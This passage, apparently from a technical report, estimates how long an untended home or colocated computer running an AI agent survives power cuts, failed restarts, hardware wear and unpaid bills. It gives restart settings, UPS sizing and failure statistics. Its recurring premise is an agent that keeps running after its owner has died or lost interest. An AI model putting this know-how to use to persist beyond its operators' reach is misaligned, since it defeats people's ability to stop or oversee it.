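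Some published figures also leave out outages caused by storms or planned work. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2025), counts only unplanned cuts and excludes those due to extreme events. But a planned outage, such as one to replace a transformer, also shuts down an agent's computer. Southern California Edison's *Annual Electric Reliability Report* (2026) gives 1.39 unplanned interruptions per customer for 2025, and 1.65 when planned ones are included.

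The statistics also cover only the utility's side of the meter, so they leave out tripped breakers and loose plugs. They exclude disconnections for unpaid bills too.

### Cuts of a few seconds

A desktop's power supply can typically keep the computer running for only about 16 milliseconds at full load after the electricity cuts out. A one-second cut, which a household may notice only from a blinking oven clock, therefore switches the computer off. Many of these short cuts are deliberate. When a branch touches an overhead line, an automatic switch cuts the power and restores it a moment later, in case the branch has fallen clear.

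Some utilities publish a separate index for momentary cuts, the Momentary Average Interruption Frequency Index (MAIFI). PG&E (2026), which supplies much of northern California, reports 1.105 momentary cuts per customer for 2025. The Florida figures in the table come from the Florida Public Service Commission's *Review of Florida's Investor-Owned Electric Utilities 2024 Service Reliability Reports* (2025). They leave out hurricanes and other extreme events, while the Southern California figures include extreme events.

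| Utility, year | Momentary cuts | Longer cuts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California Edison, 2025 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 2.7 |
| PG&E, 2025 | 1.11 | 1.60 | 2.7 |
| Florida Power & Light, 2024 | 2.0 | 0.55 | 2.6 |
| Tampa Electric, 2024 | 5.4 | 1.03 | 6.4 |
| Duke in Florida, 2024 | 1.03 | 0.83 | 1.9 |

SAIFI alone can be misleading. A computer without a battery would go off about as often on Florida Power & Light's grid as on PG&E's, even though Florida Power & Light looks almost three times as reliable by SAIFI. Florida's momentary figures would be higher still under California's threshold, because Florida counts cuts of one to five minutes as longer ones, while California counts them as momentary.

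The momentary figures can also change quickly. Duke's Florida customers averaged 6.39 momentary cuts in 2020 and 1.03 in 2024, and Duke Energy Florida reports that the number fell by another 67% in 2025. Better equipment or a change in how the company counts cuts could explain a drop that large.

Even these counts probably understate how often power problems disrupt a computer. Florida's utilities measure momentary cuts at the substation's circuit breaker, so they miss cuts caused by a switch opening for a second farther down the line. The counts also exclude voltage dips, though a deep dip can crash a computer while the lights only flicker.

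### Differences between places

The 2024 average of 11 hours was unusually high. EIA attributes about 80% of it to major events, mainly the hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton. Without major events, the average is usually about two hours a year. NREL, a US energy laboratory, reports an average of about 1.3 interruptions and 5 hours without power a year for 2013 to 2021. The hours in 2024 were more than double that average, but the number of interruptions was only about 15% higher, so by that measure 2024 was a fairly ordinary year for an untended machine.

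Customers in South Carolina went without power for an average of nearly 53 hours in 2024, the most of any state. Hawaii had the most interruptions, 4.4 per customer, but they totaled less than 10 hours, according to Utility Dive. In South Dakota, Maryland, Illinois and Massachusetts, the average customer had less than one interruption. An agent in Hawaii would thus need to restart more often than one in South Carolina, even in the year of Hurricane Helene.

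EIA published early data for 2025 in August 2026, but the accompanying article, *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026), gives a new average only for Puerto Rico. The average customer there lost power about 17 times in 2025, for a total of 36 hours in ordinary conditions and another 23 hours because of major events. In 2024, the average was 19 interruptions and more than 73 hours without power, according to EIA's *Even without hurricanes, customers in Puerto Rico lose about 27 hours* (2025). In 2022, when Hurricane Fiona cut power to the whole island, the average was almost 200 hours.

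Elsewhere, the published figures are mostly for duration. Clean Energy Wire's *German power cuts shrink to 10.5 minutes per customer* (2026) gives those for Germany, South Korea and China. In *Durchschnittliche jährliche Unterbrechungsdauer je Kunde in Minuten* (2026), the Austrian grid company Vorarlberg Netz compares itself with other countries, though its figures for the UK, Spain and Poland are from 2018.

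| Place | Year | Average time without power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vorarlberg, Austria | 2025 | 2.3 minutes | Vorarlberg Netz |
| South Korea | 2025 | 9.3 minutes | Clean Energy Wire |
| Germany | 2025 | 10.5 minutes | Clean Energy Wire |
| United Kingdom | 2018 | 39.6 minutes | Vorarlberg Netz |
| Spain | 2018 | 59.4 minutes | Vorarlberg Netz |
| China | 2024 | 2 hours | Clean Energy Wire |
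| Poland | 2018 | 2.3 hours | Vorarlberg Netz |
| United States | 2024 | 11 hours | EIA |
| Puerto Rico | 2025 | 59 hours | EIA |

The figures in the Vorarlberg comparison exclude natural disasters and planned work, so they should be compared with the American figure that excludes major events, which is two hours. That is still more than ten times the German figure. A government reply to the Bundestag puts Germany's ten-year mean at 12.7 minutes a year, so its low average isn't limited to a single year. Assuming the average cut lasts an hour, a German home would lose power about once every five years.

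### The chance of a cut in a given year

If power cuts come at random at a steady 1.5 a year, a home has a 22% chance (exp(−1.5)) of going a year without one, so 78% of homes have at least one a year. At the Southern California rate of 2.65 a year, which includes momentary cuts, the share rises to about 93%.

Eleven hours without power is only 0.13% of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the average machine would be available 99.87% of the time if it always restarted promptly. But one failed restart ends the run, and the 0.13% doesn't measure how likely that is.

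Power cuts don't fall evenly on all homes. According to the Florida review, 0.63% of Duke's customers, or 1 in 160, had more than five interruptions in 2024, not counting momentary ones or extreme events. If cuts had struck customers at random at Duke's average rate of 0.83 a year, only about 1 in 4,500 would have had that many, so some homes are evidently on less reliable lines.

The 78% is too high because some homes lose power more often than others. If half of all homes average 0.5 cuts a year and the other half 2.5, the overall average is still 1.5, but only 66% of homes have at least one cut in a given year. A machine in the first group could run for years without restarting, while one in the second would restart every few months.

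The number of power cuts can vary widely within a single utility's territory. In 2024, Tampa Electric's customers around Dade City had on average 2.53 longer cuts and 6.9 momentary ones, a total of 9.4, while those in the company's central region had 4.9 in total. California's state regulator, CPUC (2026), says that systemwide averages in that state can hide local patterns of this kind. District figures are therefore more useful than state figures to an owner deciding where to leave a machine.

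### When a storm hits one region

The average number of hours without power is even less typical of any one home. If a storm leaves one home in ten without power for 100 hours and the rest lose it for one hour each, the average is 10.9 hours. That is almost exactly the US figure for 2024, but no home's total in this example is close to it.

Time without power can also vary widely from year to year. Duke Energy Florida reports an average of 2,190 minutes (36.5 hours) without power in 2024 and 86 minutes in 2025. On a coast that gets hurricanes, a year with little time without power is weak evidence that the next will be similar.

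Southern California Edison (SCE) had a bad year in 2025. Its customers lost power for an average of 545 minutes, 408 of them on 15 days in January. On most of those days the cause was a public safety power shutoff, in which the company turns off lines so that they can't start a wildfire. The US standard classifies unusually bad days like these as "major event days". Its threshold should catch about 0.63% of days, or about two a year, but SCE had 21 in 2025.

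Those 21 days added 0.43 interruptions and 429 minutes without power to the average customer's year. That is about 17 hours per interruption, compared with two hours on ordinary days. The overall average of six or seven hours is therefore not a typical length, because it combines many short power cuts with a few very long ones.

Severe cuts also happen on very reliable grids. Stromnetz Berlin's *Working together for greater resilience* (2026) reports that two arson attacks within four months caused the city's longest power cuts in decades.

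### A range for the number of cuts

The survival estimate depends on how many times a year the power goes off for long enough to stop a computer. The central figure is 3, close to the Southern California total for 2025 of 1.65 longer cuts and 1.31 momentary ones, with planned work included. The low figure of 0.5 is for a place like Germany. It starts from one longer cut every five years, assumes momentary cuts are equally frequent, and adds a little for planned work. The high figure of 10 is slightly above the Dade City total.

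| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts per year | 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Average time between cuts | 2 years | 4 months | 5 weeks |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 39% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Puerto Rico is outside this range, with 17 power cuts a year, not counting momentary ones. The low figure is the least certain of the three because it depends on a guess about Germany's short power cuts.

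### How long a UPS lasts

A UPS, the battery unit that carries a computer through a short cut, deals easily with momentary cuts. How much it helps with longer ones depends on the load:

running time = usable battery energy / (load + the UPS's own consumption).

A fairly large home UPS might contain two 12-volt lead-acid batteries of 9 amp-hours each, which hold 216 watt-hours in total. A higher load drains lead-acid batteries faster, which reduces the share of their energy they can deliver. The table assumes that the UPS itself uses 15 watts.

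The last column estimates how many cuts would outlast the battery, based on SCE's averages for 2016 to 2025. Those averages are 1.44 momentary cuts a year, 0.90 longer cuts on ordinary days and 0.18 on major event days. The longer cuts on ordinary days lasted 1.8 hours on average, and those on major event days lasted 8.6 hours. The estimate assumes that the share of cuts longer than a time t falls as exp(−t / average length).

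| Machine | Load | Usable share (assumed) | Running time | Cuts per year that still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without a UPS | | | None | 2.5 |
| Desktop generating text | 400 W | 45% | 14 minutes | 1.0 |
| Desktop waiting for work | 80 W | 65% | 1.5 hours | 0.5 |
| Small computer and router | 15 W | 80% | 5.8 hours | 0.1 |

For the small computer, a UPS removes about 95% of the stops. The desktop benefits less, but a script that pauses the model when the UPS switches to battery moves the desktop from the second row of the table to the third. The router needs to be on the UPS too, and even then the connection works only if the internet provider's equipment in the street still has power.

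An old laptop's battery serves as a built-in UPS. With 50 watt-hours of battery and a 10-watt load, the laptop can run for five hours. But the battery loses capacity with age, especially when it stays warm and fully charged. Clavis's MacBook, whose battery is dead, rebooted 66 times. That is more often than a home in Puerto Rico typically loses power in three years, so a loose adapter or some other fault at home may have caused many of the reboots.

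### What happens when nobody replaces the battery

The lead-acid battery in a home UPS usually needs replacing after three to five years. By then it has typically lost at least a fifth of its capacity, and the decline speeds up afterwards. Heat shortens its life much as it does a capacitor's, so a battery that would last five years at 25 °C might last only two and a half in a 35 °C cupboard.

A worn battery often causes no trouble until the next power cut. The UPS beeps to warn its owner, but no one hears it in an empty house. When the power fails, the computer shuts off within seconds, so it again stops 2.5 times a year. Over a ten-year run, a UPS with a lead-acid battery therefore helps for about the first five years at most. Models with lithium iron phosphate batteries cost more but often last around ten years.

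A UPS can also cause outages, because some models cut off their output when the battery or electronics fail, even if the mains supply is fine. Suppose this happens in 2% of units a year (an invented figure), adding 2 percentage points to the hazard. If each restart has a 95% chance of success, the UPS spares the busy desktop about 1.5 restarts a year and lowers the hazard by 7.8 points, more than it adds. At a 99% restart probability it saves only 1.6 points, and the desktop would be slightly better off plugged into the wall. A UPS with a dead battery no longer prevents restarts, so it only adds risk.

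### Home batteries and solar panels

A common home battery stores 13.5 kilowatt-hours, about sixty times as much as the UPS above. If an empty house uses 150 watts for its refrigerator and other appliances and the agent's desktop averages 100 watts, the battery lasts 54 hours. With a small computer and router in place of the desktop, it lasts 82 hours. Home batteries often carry a warranty that guarantees about 70% of the original capacity after ten years, which would run the house and desktop for 38 hours.

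Some backup power systems take a noticeable fraction of a second to switch over, which can be long enough for a computer to shut off. A small UPS can bridge that gap while its own battery is good.

That would cover nearly all ordinary outages in Southern California, but not the worst ones after a hurricane. Three days after Helene struck, 900,000 of Duke's customers in the Carolinas still had no power, according to Utility Dive. *160K customers without power in Southeastern US* (Walton, 2026) reports that Hurricane Isaias cut off about 950,000 customers at its peak in October 2026, and that about one in six of them still had no power as the third day began. Florida Power & Light said its underground lines had performed eight times better than its overhead ones, so the type of line serving a home may matter as much as the battery.

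Solar panels can recharge a home battery during a long power cut. The house with the desktop uses 6 kilowatt-hours a day. A 5-kilowatt set of panels in Germany might produce 13 kilowatt-hours on an average day but only 4 in midwinter (both rough assumptions). In summer the house could run indefinitely, while in December a full battery would last about a week, or longer if the owner had emptied and unplugged the refrigerator before leaving. Most panels without a battery shut down when the grid does, to avoid electrocuting anyone repairing the line.

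## Does the machine start again by itself after the power returns?

An ordinary desktop usually stays off when the power returns because that is its default setting. The first power cut therefore ends the untended run, even if every part still works. The owner can change the setting in a few minutes, but the machine must also find its drive, start without needing a password, connect to the network and launch the agent.

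### Cuts per year and restart probability

If the power goes off c times a year and the machine restarts by itself with probability r, each cut ends the run with probability 1 − r. The hazard of a permanent stop is

h = c(1 − r),

and the mean life, if nothing else stops the machine, is 1 / (c(1 − r)). At 1.5 cuts a year, roughly the US average without momentary cuts, the mean life is 8 months if r is 0, 16 months if r is 0.5 and 6.7 years if r is 0.9. The table adds the low, central and high estimates of 0.5, 3 and 10 cuts a year.

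| Cuts per year | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.95 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 40 years | 200 years |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 16 months | 6.7 years | 13 years | 67 years |
| 3 | 4 months | 8 months | 3.3 years | 6.7 years | 33 years |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |

Raising r, the probability that the machine restarts by itself after a power cut, from 90% to 99% helps as much as moving to a place with a tenth as many cuts. At three cuts a year, r must exceed 97% for power cuts to be a smaller hazard than failures of the power supply, motherboard, fans and router combined.

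The formula assumes that restarts are independent and all have the same chance of success, which suits one machine better than a group. Suppose half of all machines never restart and the other half restart 99% of the time. The average r is 0.495, and at 1.5 cuts a year the formula gives 22% still running after two years. The true figure is 51%, because nearly all of the second group keep running.

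### The setting that switches the board on

When mains power returns, the power supply first feeds a standby circuit on the motherboard. According to Intel's documentation for a recent line of Core processors, a single bit in the chipset then determines whether the computer starts or waits for someone to press the power button. The owner can set that bit through the firmware, the built-in program that runs before the operating system.

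ASUS's *[Motherboard]BIOS item-Restore AC Power Loss function* lists the three usual settings. "Power Off" leaves the machine off, "Power On" starts it, and "Last State" returns it to the state it was in before the cut. The default is "Power Off", as it is for HP's business desktops (HP, 2025) and Dell's OptiPlex 7080. Server makers more often choose "Last State", which Supermicro gives as the default for one server board. Lenovo's *ACPI Configuration* also lists it as a default. A few boards offer no choice. Supermicro told the owner of another model that its chipset could not support automatic restart.

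Apple's *Mac User Guide* lists a similar option among the energy settings. Apple's *Turn on a Mac mini, Mac Studio, or iMac* describes a newer option that starts the computer whenever it receives power. It requires macOS 26.5 and a Mac mini or iMac from 2024 or later, or a Mac Studio from 2025 or later. A Mac may not behave as its settings indicate. On the MacRumors forum, Furby2005 complained that two iMacs restarted after each of two recent power failures, although their default settings should have kept them off.

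An HP business laptop stays off when mains power returns if a long power cut has drained its battery, because the option "Power On When AC Detected" is off by default. HP's laptops also pause by default during start-up to warn about battery errors, and a laptop that has spent five years plugged in is quite likely to have such an error.

Most single-board computers, including the Raspberry Pi, start as soon as they receive power. This is the only one of the three types that normally needs no change.

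| | Desktop | Laptop | Single-board computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a one-second cut | Switches off | Keeps running on its battery | Usually switches off |
| When power returns after a long cut | Stays off by default | Often stays off by default | Starts |
| Common obstacle | Firmware setting | Firmware setting, battery warning | Damaged memory card |
| What the owner should change | Select "Power On" | Turn on start with mains power, turn off battery warning | Usually nothing in the firmware |

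### Very short cuts and clean shutdowns

Even with the right setting, a desktop may stay off after a very short power cut. The capacitors in the power supply hold some charge after the mains fail, so a one-second cut can crash the computer without fully resetting the standby circuit. ASUS says the setting works only if the board has lost power completely, and recommends leaving the power supply switched off for 30 seconds when testing it. Huawei's *Changing the AC Recovery setting in the BIOS* gives a similar warning for the company's desktops.

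This matters because momentary cuts are nearly as common as longer ones in Southern California, at 1.31 and 1.65 a year. If a desktop restarted after 90% of the momentary cuts and 99% of the longer ones (both assumed), its hazard would be

1.31 × 0.10 + 1.65 × 0.01 = 0.15, or 15% a year.

Almost nine-tenths of that comes from the momentary cuts, which even a small UPS would bridge while its battery was good.

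A UPS can also leave a computer switched off. Many owners install a program that shuts the computer down cleanly before the battery runs out. If the mains return just after the shutdown, the UPS never stops supplying power, so the board detects no power loss and stays off. Some UPS models avoid this by switching their outlets off and on when the mains return. That works if the board is set to "Power On" but fails with "Last State", because the computer was already off when the outlets lost power.

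"Power On" also gives a computer that stays off after a momentary cut a second chance to start at the next longer cut. At 1.65 longer cuts a year, the average wait is seven months. The agent would miss a lot of mail, but the stop would count as an interruption.

A daily start-up time is a quicker fallback. HP's business computers have a scheduled power-on menu, and Dell's OptiPlex has a similar setting called "Auto On Time". Either should start a machine that is off but still has mains power, as long as its clock is right. Waking the computer over the network is less dependable, since Intel notes that one of the signals expansion cards use for this cannot wake the system after a power failure.

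### When the clock battery runs flat

A coin-sized battery on the motherboard keeps the clock running while the mains power is off. It also preserves certain chipset registers, including the one that holds the restart setting. A common cell stores about 220 milliamp-hours. Assuming the clock draws 5 microamps, the cell lasts 44,000 hours, or about five years, without mains power. It drains far more slowly in a computer that stays plugged in, so a new cell could last through a ten-year run. A second-hand desktop stored unplugged for years may have a nearly flat cell.

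On several Dell servers, a battery failure returns the register to its default value, according to *PowerEdge*, a Dell support article from May 2026. The server then switches on whenever power arrives, even if its owner had selected "Off". For an untended agent, this is better than a failure that leaves the server off.

A desktop may behave differently. Intel describes a reset that returns the battery-backed registers to their defaults, but the board's firmware may then overwrite them with factory settings, which usually include "Power Off". Many older boards also stop at a message about lost settings until someone presses a key.

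A computer that starts with the wrong date, such as one in 2019, will also reject the security certificates of most websites, including the model provider's, because the certificates' start dates are later than the computer's date. Operating systems normally correct the clock over the internet within a minute or so. Many single-board computers have no clock battery and rely on this correction at every start.

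### Passwords and other prompts

Encryption protects an absent owner's files, but it often makes an unaided restart impossible. Dell's manual for a recent desktop describes a system password and a drive password that the owner can set in the firmware. If nobody types the password within about ten minutes, the computer shuts down, so r is zero with either password on.

The manual also describes a bypass that skips the password when the operating system restarts the computer. With this bypass, the agent might come back after an owner chooses "Restart" from a menu but not after a power cut, so unplugging the computer is the better test.

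Whether an encrypted drive unlocks without a person present depends on the operating system. Windows' BitLocker commonly unlocks the drive by itself, using a key held in a security chip. Linux disk encryption requires a passphrase by default, and a Mac with FileVault requires a user's password. BitLocker can also require a long recovery key when the firmware settings change, and HP's newer business computers include more settings in that check than its older ones. A flat clock battery that reset those settings might therefore lock the drive.

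Less obvious prompts can also interrupt a start-up. By default, HP's firmware notifies the user when the amount of memory changes. If one of two memory modules failed, a computer that could run on the other might wait at a message instead of starting. Some desktops also won't start without a keyboard or monitor until the owner changes a setting. The owner can easily miss this problem if both are still attached during the test.

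### What sudden power loss does to a solid-state drive

The drive may be writing when the power fails. Zheng, Tucek and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Robustness of SSDs under Power Fault*, tested 15 solid-state drives and found that 13 lost or damaged data. *Reliability Analysis of SSDs Under Power Fault* (Zheng, Tucek and colleagues, 2016) extended the test to 17 drives from six manufacturers.

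A custom circuit cut each drive's power at a random moment while a computer wrote records across the drive. Every record carried a checksum, a time and its intended location, so after restoring power the researchers could read the records back and see which were damaged, missing or out of order. Some drives had more than one problem.

| Result | Solid-state drives |
|---|---|
| Writes missing or out of order | 9 |
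| Record partly new and partly old | 3 |
| Random wrong bits | 3 |
| About 30% of the drive inaccessible | 1 |
| Drive completely dead | 1 |
| No problem | 3 |

The three drives without problems all had power-loss protection, typically a large capacitor that lets the drive finish its work after the power fails. Two other protected drives still had errors. Price was a poor guide to reliability, since two expensive "enterprise-class" drives were among those that left records half-written.

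Some of the errors came from a bug in the version of Linux used in the tests, which affected the command that tells a drive to save its data. Fixing the bug reduced the share of power cuts that caused missing or misordered writes from 100% to 4% on one drive and from 98% to 34% on another. Three of the six drives that Zheng and colleagues retested no longer had these errors.

For an untended machine, the dead drive and the one that lost 30% of its space matter most. The main test applied 3,457 power cuts, and about one in 1,700 ruined a drive. At three cuts a year, the average annual chance of losing a drive this way is less than 0.2%. But one of the two drives failed after 136 cuts, which would take 45 years at that rate, and the other failed after only eight, which would take less than three years.

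These drives date from 2009 to 2012, and newer firmware may handle power loss better. A drive is also much less likely to be writing when the power fails if its agent mostly waits for mail than if it is under constant load. But a sample of 17 could easily miss a bad model, and the study did not include memory cards.

### A hard-drive defect that appeared at power-up

Hard drives have to spin up again after every power cut, which can expose a fault that does not show while they are running. In early 2026, Backblaze found two mechanical defects in a group of its drives whose failure rate had long been acceptable. One defect affected spin-up and the other affected writing. A drive could have either defect, both or neither, depending partly on its age, which made the cause harder to find.

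Cycling the drives less often and holding them in reserve reduced the risk without repairing a single one.

A drive with this defect might run well for three years and then fail to restart after a two-second power cut. Statistics from data centres, where power is steadier than in a home, would probably understate that risk. Backblaze did not publish a failure rate per power cycle, so there is no good way to add the defect to the estimate for an ordinary drive.

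### Journals and disk checks

Saving one file usually changes several parts of a drive, such as the file's contents, its recorded size and the map of free space. If the power fails between those changes, the records don't match. A journaling file system first writes a description of the changes to a log, then marks the entry complete, and then makes the changes themselves. After a power cut, it redoes the changes in any complete entries and ignores unfinished ones. This usually takes seconds, and most power cuts do no lasting harm to the file system.

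By default, most systems protect only the file system's structure this way, so the agent may still lose the last few seconds of its notes. The method also depends on the drive saving each log entry before the change it describes. Zheng and colleagues point out that a drive that drops or reorders writes can leave a database with wrong contents even after recovery. Their results suggest that some drives did this often.

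When the filesystem journal isn't enough, Linux commonly repairs simple errors and stops at a maintenance prompt for more serious ones. An owner can set it to attempt every repair, which risks losing some files but is better than leaving the machine stopped when nobody is there to respond. A missing second drive can cause the same halt. A desktop that keeps its agent on a solid-state drive may run for years after its hard drive dies, then fail to start after the next power cut because Linux is still set to load the hard drive at startup. Marking that drive as optional prevents this.

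After a few failed starts in a row, Windows opens a recovery screen and may wait there for someone to choose an option. A storm that makes the power flicker could interrupt several starts within ten minutes.

### The network and the agent

The router restarts at the same time as the computer and may need a few minutes to reconnect. A small computer can be ready in 30 seconds, so the agent may start before it has an internet connection. If the agent exits when its first request fails, something has to start it again later.

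On most Linux systems, a service manager restarts the agent if the owner has installed it as a service and turned on automatic restarts. By default, though, the manager stops trying after five starts within ten seconds. An agent that exits immediately when it has no network connection can reach that limit long before the router is ready. A 30-second delay between attempts avoids the problem.

A program that the owner launched by hand in a terminal window doesn't restart on its own. Some services start only after a particular user logs in, so a computer can sit at its login screen with a working network and no agent running. Wi-Fi sometimes connects only after login too. If a desktop runs its own language model, the model's server also has to start as a service.

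### Surges

Lightning and grid switching can briefly raise the voltage far above normal, sometimes just as the power comes back. Such a surge can destroy a power supply or reach the router through a telephone or cable line. Zheng and colleagues mention a power spike as one possible cause of their drive's failure.

Surge protectors absorb the excess, but their usual component wears out a little with each large surge. After several years a protector may still pass electricity normally but offer little protection, and in an empty house nobody will see its warning light go out. If one power cut in a thousand destroyed a part (an invented figure), three cuts a year would add 0.3 percentage points to the annual hazard. Failure rates for power supplies and motherboards already include some of this damage, so the estimate below does not add it again.

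### A range for the restart probability

Nobody appears to have measured how often home computers come back by themselves after a power cut (r). The closest figure is for data centres. *Copysets* (Cidon, Rumble and colleagues, 2013) reports that 0.5 to 1% of servers typically fail to come back after a power cut to a whole cluster, so r is 99 to 99.5%. Those servers start automatically, and staff maintain them. A well-prepared home machine might do about as well, but few owners will have checked every step of the restart.

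For a desktop that its owner has set to restart but never properly tested, r is the product of the chances at each step. These are guesses:

0.98 (board switches on) × 0.999 (drive survives) × 0.99 (no prompt or serious disk error) × 0.98 (network and agent start) = 0.95.

The low-hazard case assumes 99%, as in a data centre, and the high-hazard case assumes 90%.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
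| Cuts per year | 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Restart probability | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| Hazard per year | 0.5% | 15% | 100% |
| No failed restart after 1 year | 99.5% | 86% | 37% |
| No failed restart after 5 years | 98% | 47% | 1% |
| Median time to a failed restart | 139 years | 4.6 years | 8 months |

A desktop on factory settings falls outside this range because it never restarts by itself after a power cut. At three cuts a year, its median run is about 12 weeks.

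Pulling the plug once would reveal a wrong firmware setting, a password prompt or an agent that doesn't start by itself. A one-second cut and a cut of several minutes are both worth testing. More tests soon stop being useful, because a machine with an r of only 74% would still restart ten times in a row one time in twenty. Showing that r is at least 99% to the same standard would take about 300 successful restarts in a row.

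## What changes in a colocation facility, and what happens when bills go unpaid?

A colocation facility is a data centre that rents rack space, power and an internet connection to people who bring their own machines. It prevents nearly all the power cuts that would stop a home computer, but it charges rent every month. At home, somebody has to keep paying the electricity bill. In either place, an unpaid bill can get a working machine switched off within a few months.

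### Two feeds and a generator

Many facilities run two separate power feeds to each rack. Each feed has a large UPS that carries the load for the minute or so a diesel generator takes to start. Cooling units keep the air entering the machines at a steady temperature, usually in the low to mid twenties Celsius, and filters remove most of the dust.

Uptime Institute, a consultancy that certifies data centres, surveys their operators every year. In its 2026 survey, 44% of operators said they mostly use "2N" power, meaning two complete sets of equipment that can each carry the whole load (Uptime Institute, 2026). Another 40% mostly use "N+1", which adds one spare unit to the number the load requires.

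A home desktop gets only part of this protection because it has one power supply and one cord. If it is plugged into feed A, it shuts off when feed A fails, even if feed B still works. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that outages linked to single-corded machines increased significantly between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. A small transfer switch in the rack can move a single cord from one feed to the other, though the switch can fail too.

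Staff at a colocation facility look after the building and leave the machines to their owners. Tier.Net's *Colocation Hosting Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for maintenance and repairs, and the company charges extra for "remote hands", technicians who work on a machine at its owner's request. An owner who has died or lost interest won't ask, so a frozen computer stays frozen, just as it would at home.

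A colocation facility may also move the machine, a risk that doesn't exist in a spare room. Centersquare's *Master Services Agreement* (2024) allows the company to move a customer's equipment within the building, or to another one in the same metropolitan area, after 60 days' written notice. If the agent is untended, nobody reads the notice, and the machine has to survive being shut down, moved and restarted.

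### How often facilities fail

Of 715 respondents to the 2026 survey, 47% said their organisation had an impactful outage in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. Among those with an outage, 27% rated the worst one as significant, serious or severe, and the rest called it minimal or negligible. Power was the main cause of 56% of the most recent outages respondents described.

These shares imply that about 12.7% of organisations (0.47 × 0.27) had a significant or worse outage in three years, or roughly 4.5% a year. If power caused 56% of those, the rate of significant power outages is 2.5% a year. If every outage counts, whatever its severity or cause, the rate is 21% a year. A single-corded machine might therefore lose power between once in five years and once in forty. A middle estimate is once in ten years, compared with about three times a year in the central case for a home.

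The survey is only a rough guide here. Respondents answer for whole organisations, and one with twenty sites has twenty chances of an outage, so the rate per site is probably lower. But an operator may not count a tripped breaker in a single rack as impactful, although it ends the run of any machine in that rack. Uptime Institute also attributes part of the improvement since 2020 to its sample, which includes more large, new and well-run sites each year, so a cheap facility in an old building could do much worse.

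The figures for causes are even less certain, because they come from only 85 answers. Power's share was 54% in 2024, 45% in 2025 and 56% in 2026, and chance alone could easily produce an 11-point swing in samples this small. Uptime Institute doesn't count grid failures as a cause, since it expects a resilient data centre to supply its own power when the grid fails. If the generator doesn't start, Uptime counts the outage as a generator failure.

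The equipment meant to protect against power loss is itself a common cause of major power-related outages. Donnellan and colleagues asked 129 respondents who had experienced such outages to name up to three common causes. UPS failures were named by 39%, transfer switches by 34% and generators by 28%.

Batteries can also destroy a facility's machines. In the third quarter of 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a South Korean government site. Donnellan and colleagues report that the fire disrupted hundreds of systems and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. Lithium batteries also caused a fire in New Delhi that affected Google and other customers, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews' *Пожар из-за литиевых АКБ в индийском ЦОД STT GDC нанёс масштабный ущерб* (2026). The Irish Times' *Even the cloud cannot solve everything*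 (2026) reports that one company feared it had lost more than 20 years of business data.

Data-centre fires and power failures rarely affect any one machine. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026) reports that the Energy Incident Register, a public list of safety incidents, had 8 such events worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 by mid-October. If the world has around 10,000 data centres (a rough guess), 20 incidents a year is a 0.2% chance per site. The register must miss many small incidents, but even a large fire may spare some racks.

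A cooling failure can be worse for an untended machine than a power cut. In late 2025, a maintenance mistake stopped the chillers at a CyrusOne facility that served the exchange operator CME, causing an 11-hour outage. A desktop that overheats shuts itself off while its outlet still has power, so the "Power On" setting won't restart it once the room has cooled, but a daily start-up time will.

### Which hazards fall

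The table compares the central estimates for a home with rough estimates for a facility over the first five years of a machine's life. The facility's power figure assumes one power cut in ten years and the same 95% restart probability as at home.

| Cause of a permanent stop | At home, per year | In a facility, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Failed restart after a power cut | 15% | 0.5% |
| Router and modem | 1% | Close to 0 |
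| Hard drive | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Solid-state drive | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Power supply and fans | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Motherboard, processor, memory | 2% | 2% |
| Graphics card | 3% | 3% |

Nearly all of the improvement from colocation comes from the power supply. The facility's staff also maintain and repair the network equipment that replaces the home router, because other customers need it.

Parts wear out at much the same rate in a colocation facility as elsewhere. Most of the failure rates for drives and graphics cards already come from data centres, so moving a machine into one can remove only the extra failures allowed for worse room conditions. Hard drives may even do slightly worse there because of vibration from neighbouring machines.

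A colocation facility's cooler, cleaner air helps most when the machine would otherwise run somewhere hot or dusty. A busy desktop in a closed cupboard might sit in air at 45 °C. In a facility at 25 °C, its capacitors would age about a quarter as fast, and its hard drive's failure rate would fall by about a third. A desktop already in an airy room at 22 °C would gain almost nothing except protection from dust.

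### What the electricity costs

EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) puts the average US residential price at 18.16 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, up 3.4% from a year earlier. A machine that draws 30 watts all year uses 263 kilowatt-hours (0.03 kW × 8,760 hours), which costs $48 at that price.

| Machine | Average load | Energy per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-board computer | 5 W | 44 kWh | $8 |
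| Laptop or small desktop | 30 W | 263 kWh | $48 |
| Desktop with a graphics card, mostly waiting | 80 W | 701 kWh | $127 |
| The same desktop, generating text nonstop | 400 W | 3,504 kWh | $636 |

If the rest of the household stays in the home, the 30-watt machine adds $4 a month to a bill they pay anyway, and they probably won't notice. The 400-watt machine adds $53 a month and gives off a lot of heat, so somebody is likely to look for the cause.

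Renting space in a rack usually costs more than running a small machine at home. At an assumed $75 a month, the first year costs $900. Centersquare raises most recurring charges by at least 3% a year, and at that rate ten years would cost about $10,300.

### When nobody pays for the home's electricity

In the United States, a utility can't normally cut off a household on the day a payment is late. The rules differ by state, but the company usually has to send a written final notice first, often about ten days ahead. If a bill arrives on April 1 and is due on April 22, the final notice might follow in early May and the shutoff later that month. Companies often wait longer when the debt is small, as it would be for an empty house running one small computer.

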